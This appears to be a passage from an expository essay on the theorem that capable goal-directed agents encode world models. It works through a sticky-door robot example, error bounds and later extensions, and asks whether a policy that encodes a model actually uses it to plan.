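Altair also lists stronger and weaker forms that a theorem might take. One is that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this type in *General agents contain world models*. By "world model" they mean a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment goes to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The term has no settled meaning, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and people also use it for learned simulators and video-generation models.

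The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and action, and must not change over time. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, given a goal and a history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as an ideal agent would.

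The recovery procedure consists of asking the agent to choose between two bets and observing its first action. Suppose a robot in room A tries to go through a sticky door to room B. The attempt succeeds 70% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the robot the following goal:

- either beep, then try the door ten times and get through at most k times;
- or flash a light, then try the door ten times and get through more than k times.

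After each attempt, the robot has to go back to A. It can't influence how often it gets through, so the best it can do is pick the likelier result. The observer asks the question again for different values of k:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

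With 10 attempts, an ideal robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7. The procedure subtracts one half from 7 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a complete world model.

A less capable robot gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, the robot may beep at k = 6, because a 0.35 chance of success is still more than half of 0.65. It may also wait until k = 8, so the estimate can be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

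|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten attempts at the door make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt counts as two subgoals and the beep or flash as one. For an ideal robot, the error is then at most about 0.14. With a thousand attempts, the bound falls to about 0.014. The bound is loose for rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the bound for ten attempts would be 0.03, three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning much about unlikely results.

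The theorem applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly. To reach room B in one step, a robot needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there. It makes the same choice whether its two best actions have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or of 0.51 and 0.50.

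In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes some of the assumptions. He extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, for which the observer looks at which first action is more probable. Here δ must be below one half, because a robot that tossed a fair coin between beeping and flashing could succeed half the time, whatever k was. That is always at least half as good as the best choice, but the observer would learn nothing about the door from it. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of the environment, and shows that simpler goals are enough. In the ten-attempt question, all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures are listed as ways to meet the goal, whereas his goals need only two alternatives each.

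Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked fairly well. The agents planned their actions with a learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but doesn't test it on agents built without one.

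### Does the agent use the model?

The theorem is about policies, which Richens and colleagues define as mappings from histories and goals to actions. They say explicitly that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but doesn't show what the agent knows or prove that it uses the model to plan.

The procedure receives only a machine's choices, so it can't distinguish a planner from a lookup table. Suppose somebody runs a planning robot on every goal up to depth 21 and every history up to some enormous length, and records its actions in a table. A machine that uses the table will succeed almost as often as the robot. If the observer asks it about the sticky door, it also switches at k = 7, and the procedure again returns 0.65. But the machine only matches goals and histories with rows, and never predicts what the door will do.

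According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a capable agent of reasonable size could not contain this table and must generate its choices from something much smaller. This is a good reason to expect that its program exploits regularities in the environment. But to conclude that the program plans, we would need a link between short programs and agent-like structure, which Altair has not yet managed to state precisely.

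The result is still stronger than some older claims that agents have models. Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller has a deterministic policy, which could be to do the same thing in every state. It does not show, as is sometimes supposed, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 attributes beliefs to any agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms, but those beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment. The estimate of 0.65, by contrast, is close to the truth about the door. The same procedure also works for every agent and environment that the theorem covers, so we did not make up an interpretation to fit this agent, as we could for a rock.

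If the agent is wrong about the world, the procedure can instead recover the agent's mistaken model. For this, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than that the agent is competent. But this presupposes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which is part of what the observer wanted to find out.

To show that an agent uses a model, researchers can change something inside the agent and see whether its actions change to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular as proof that the agent has a model, since it relies on the agent responding to the change as an agent with a model would. It is better evidence about whether the agent uses the model. For example, when look-ahead is on a clean A, it goes right because it predicts that Right will take it to B. If we change the predicted result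 of Right from B to A, the score for Right falls from 3 to 2, all three actions tie, and the cleaner chooses Left. Dirt-first has the same four-row mapping but contains no prediction to edit, which an observer can find out only by looking inside the cleaner.
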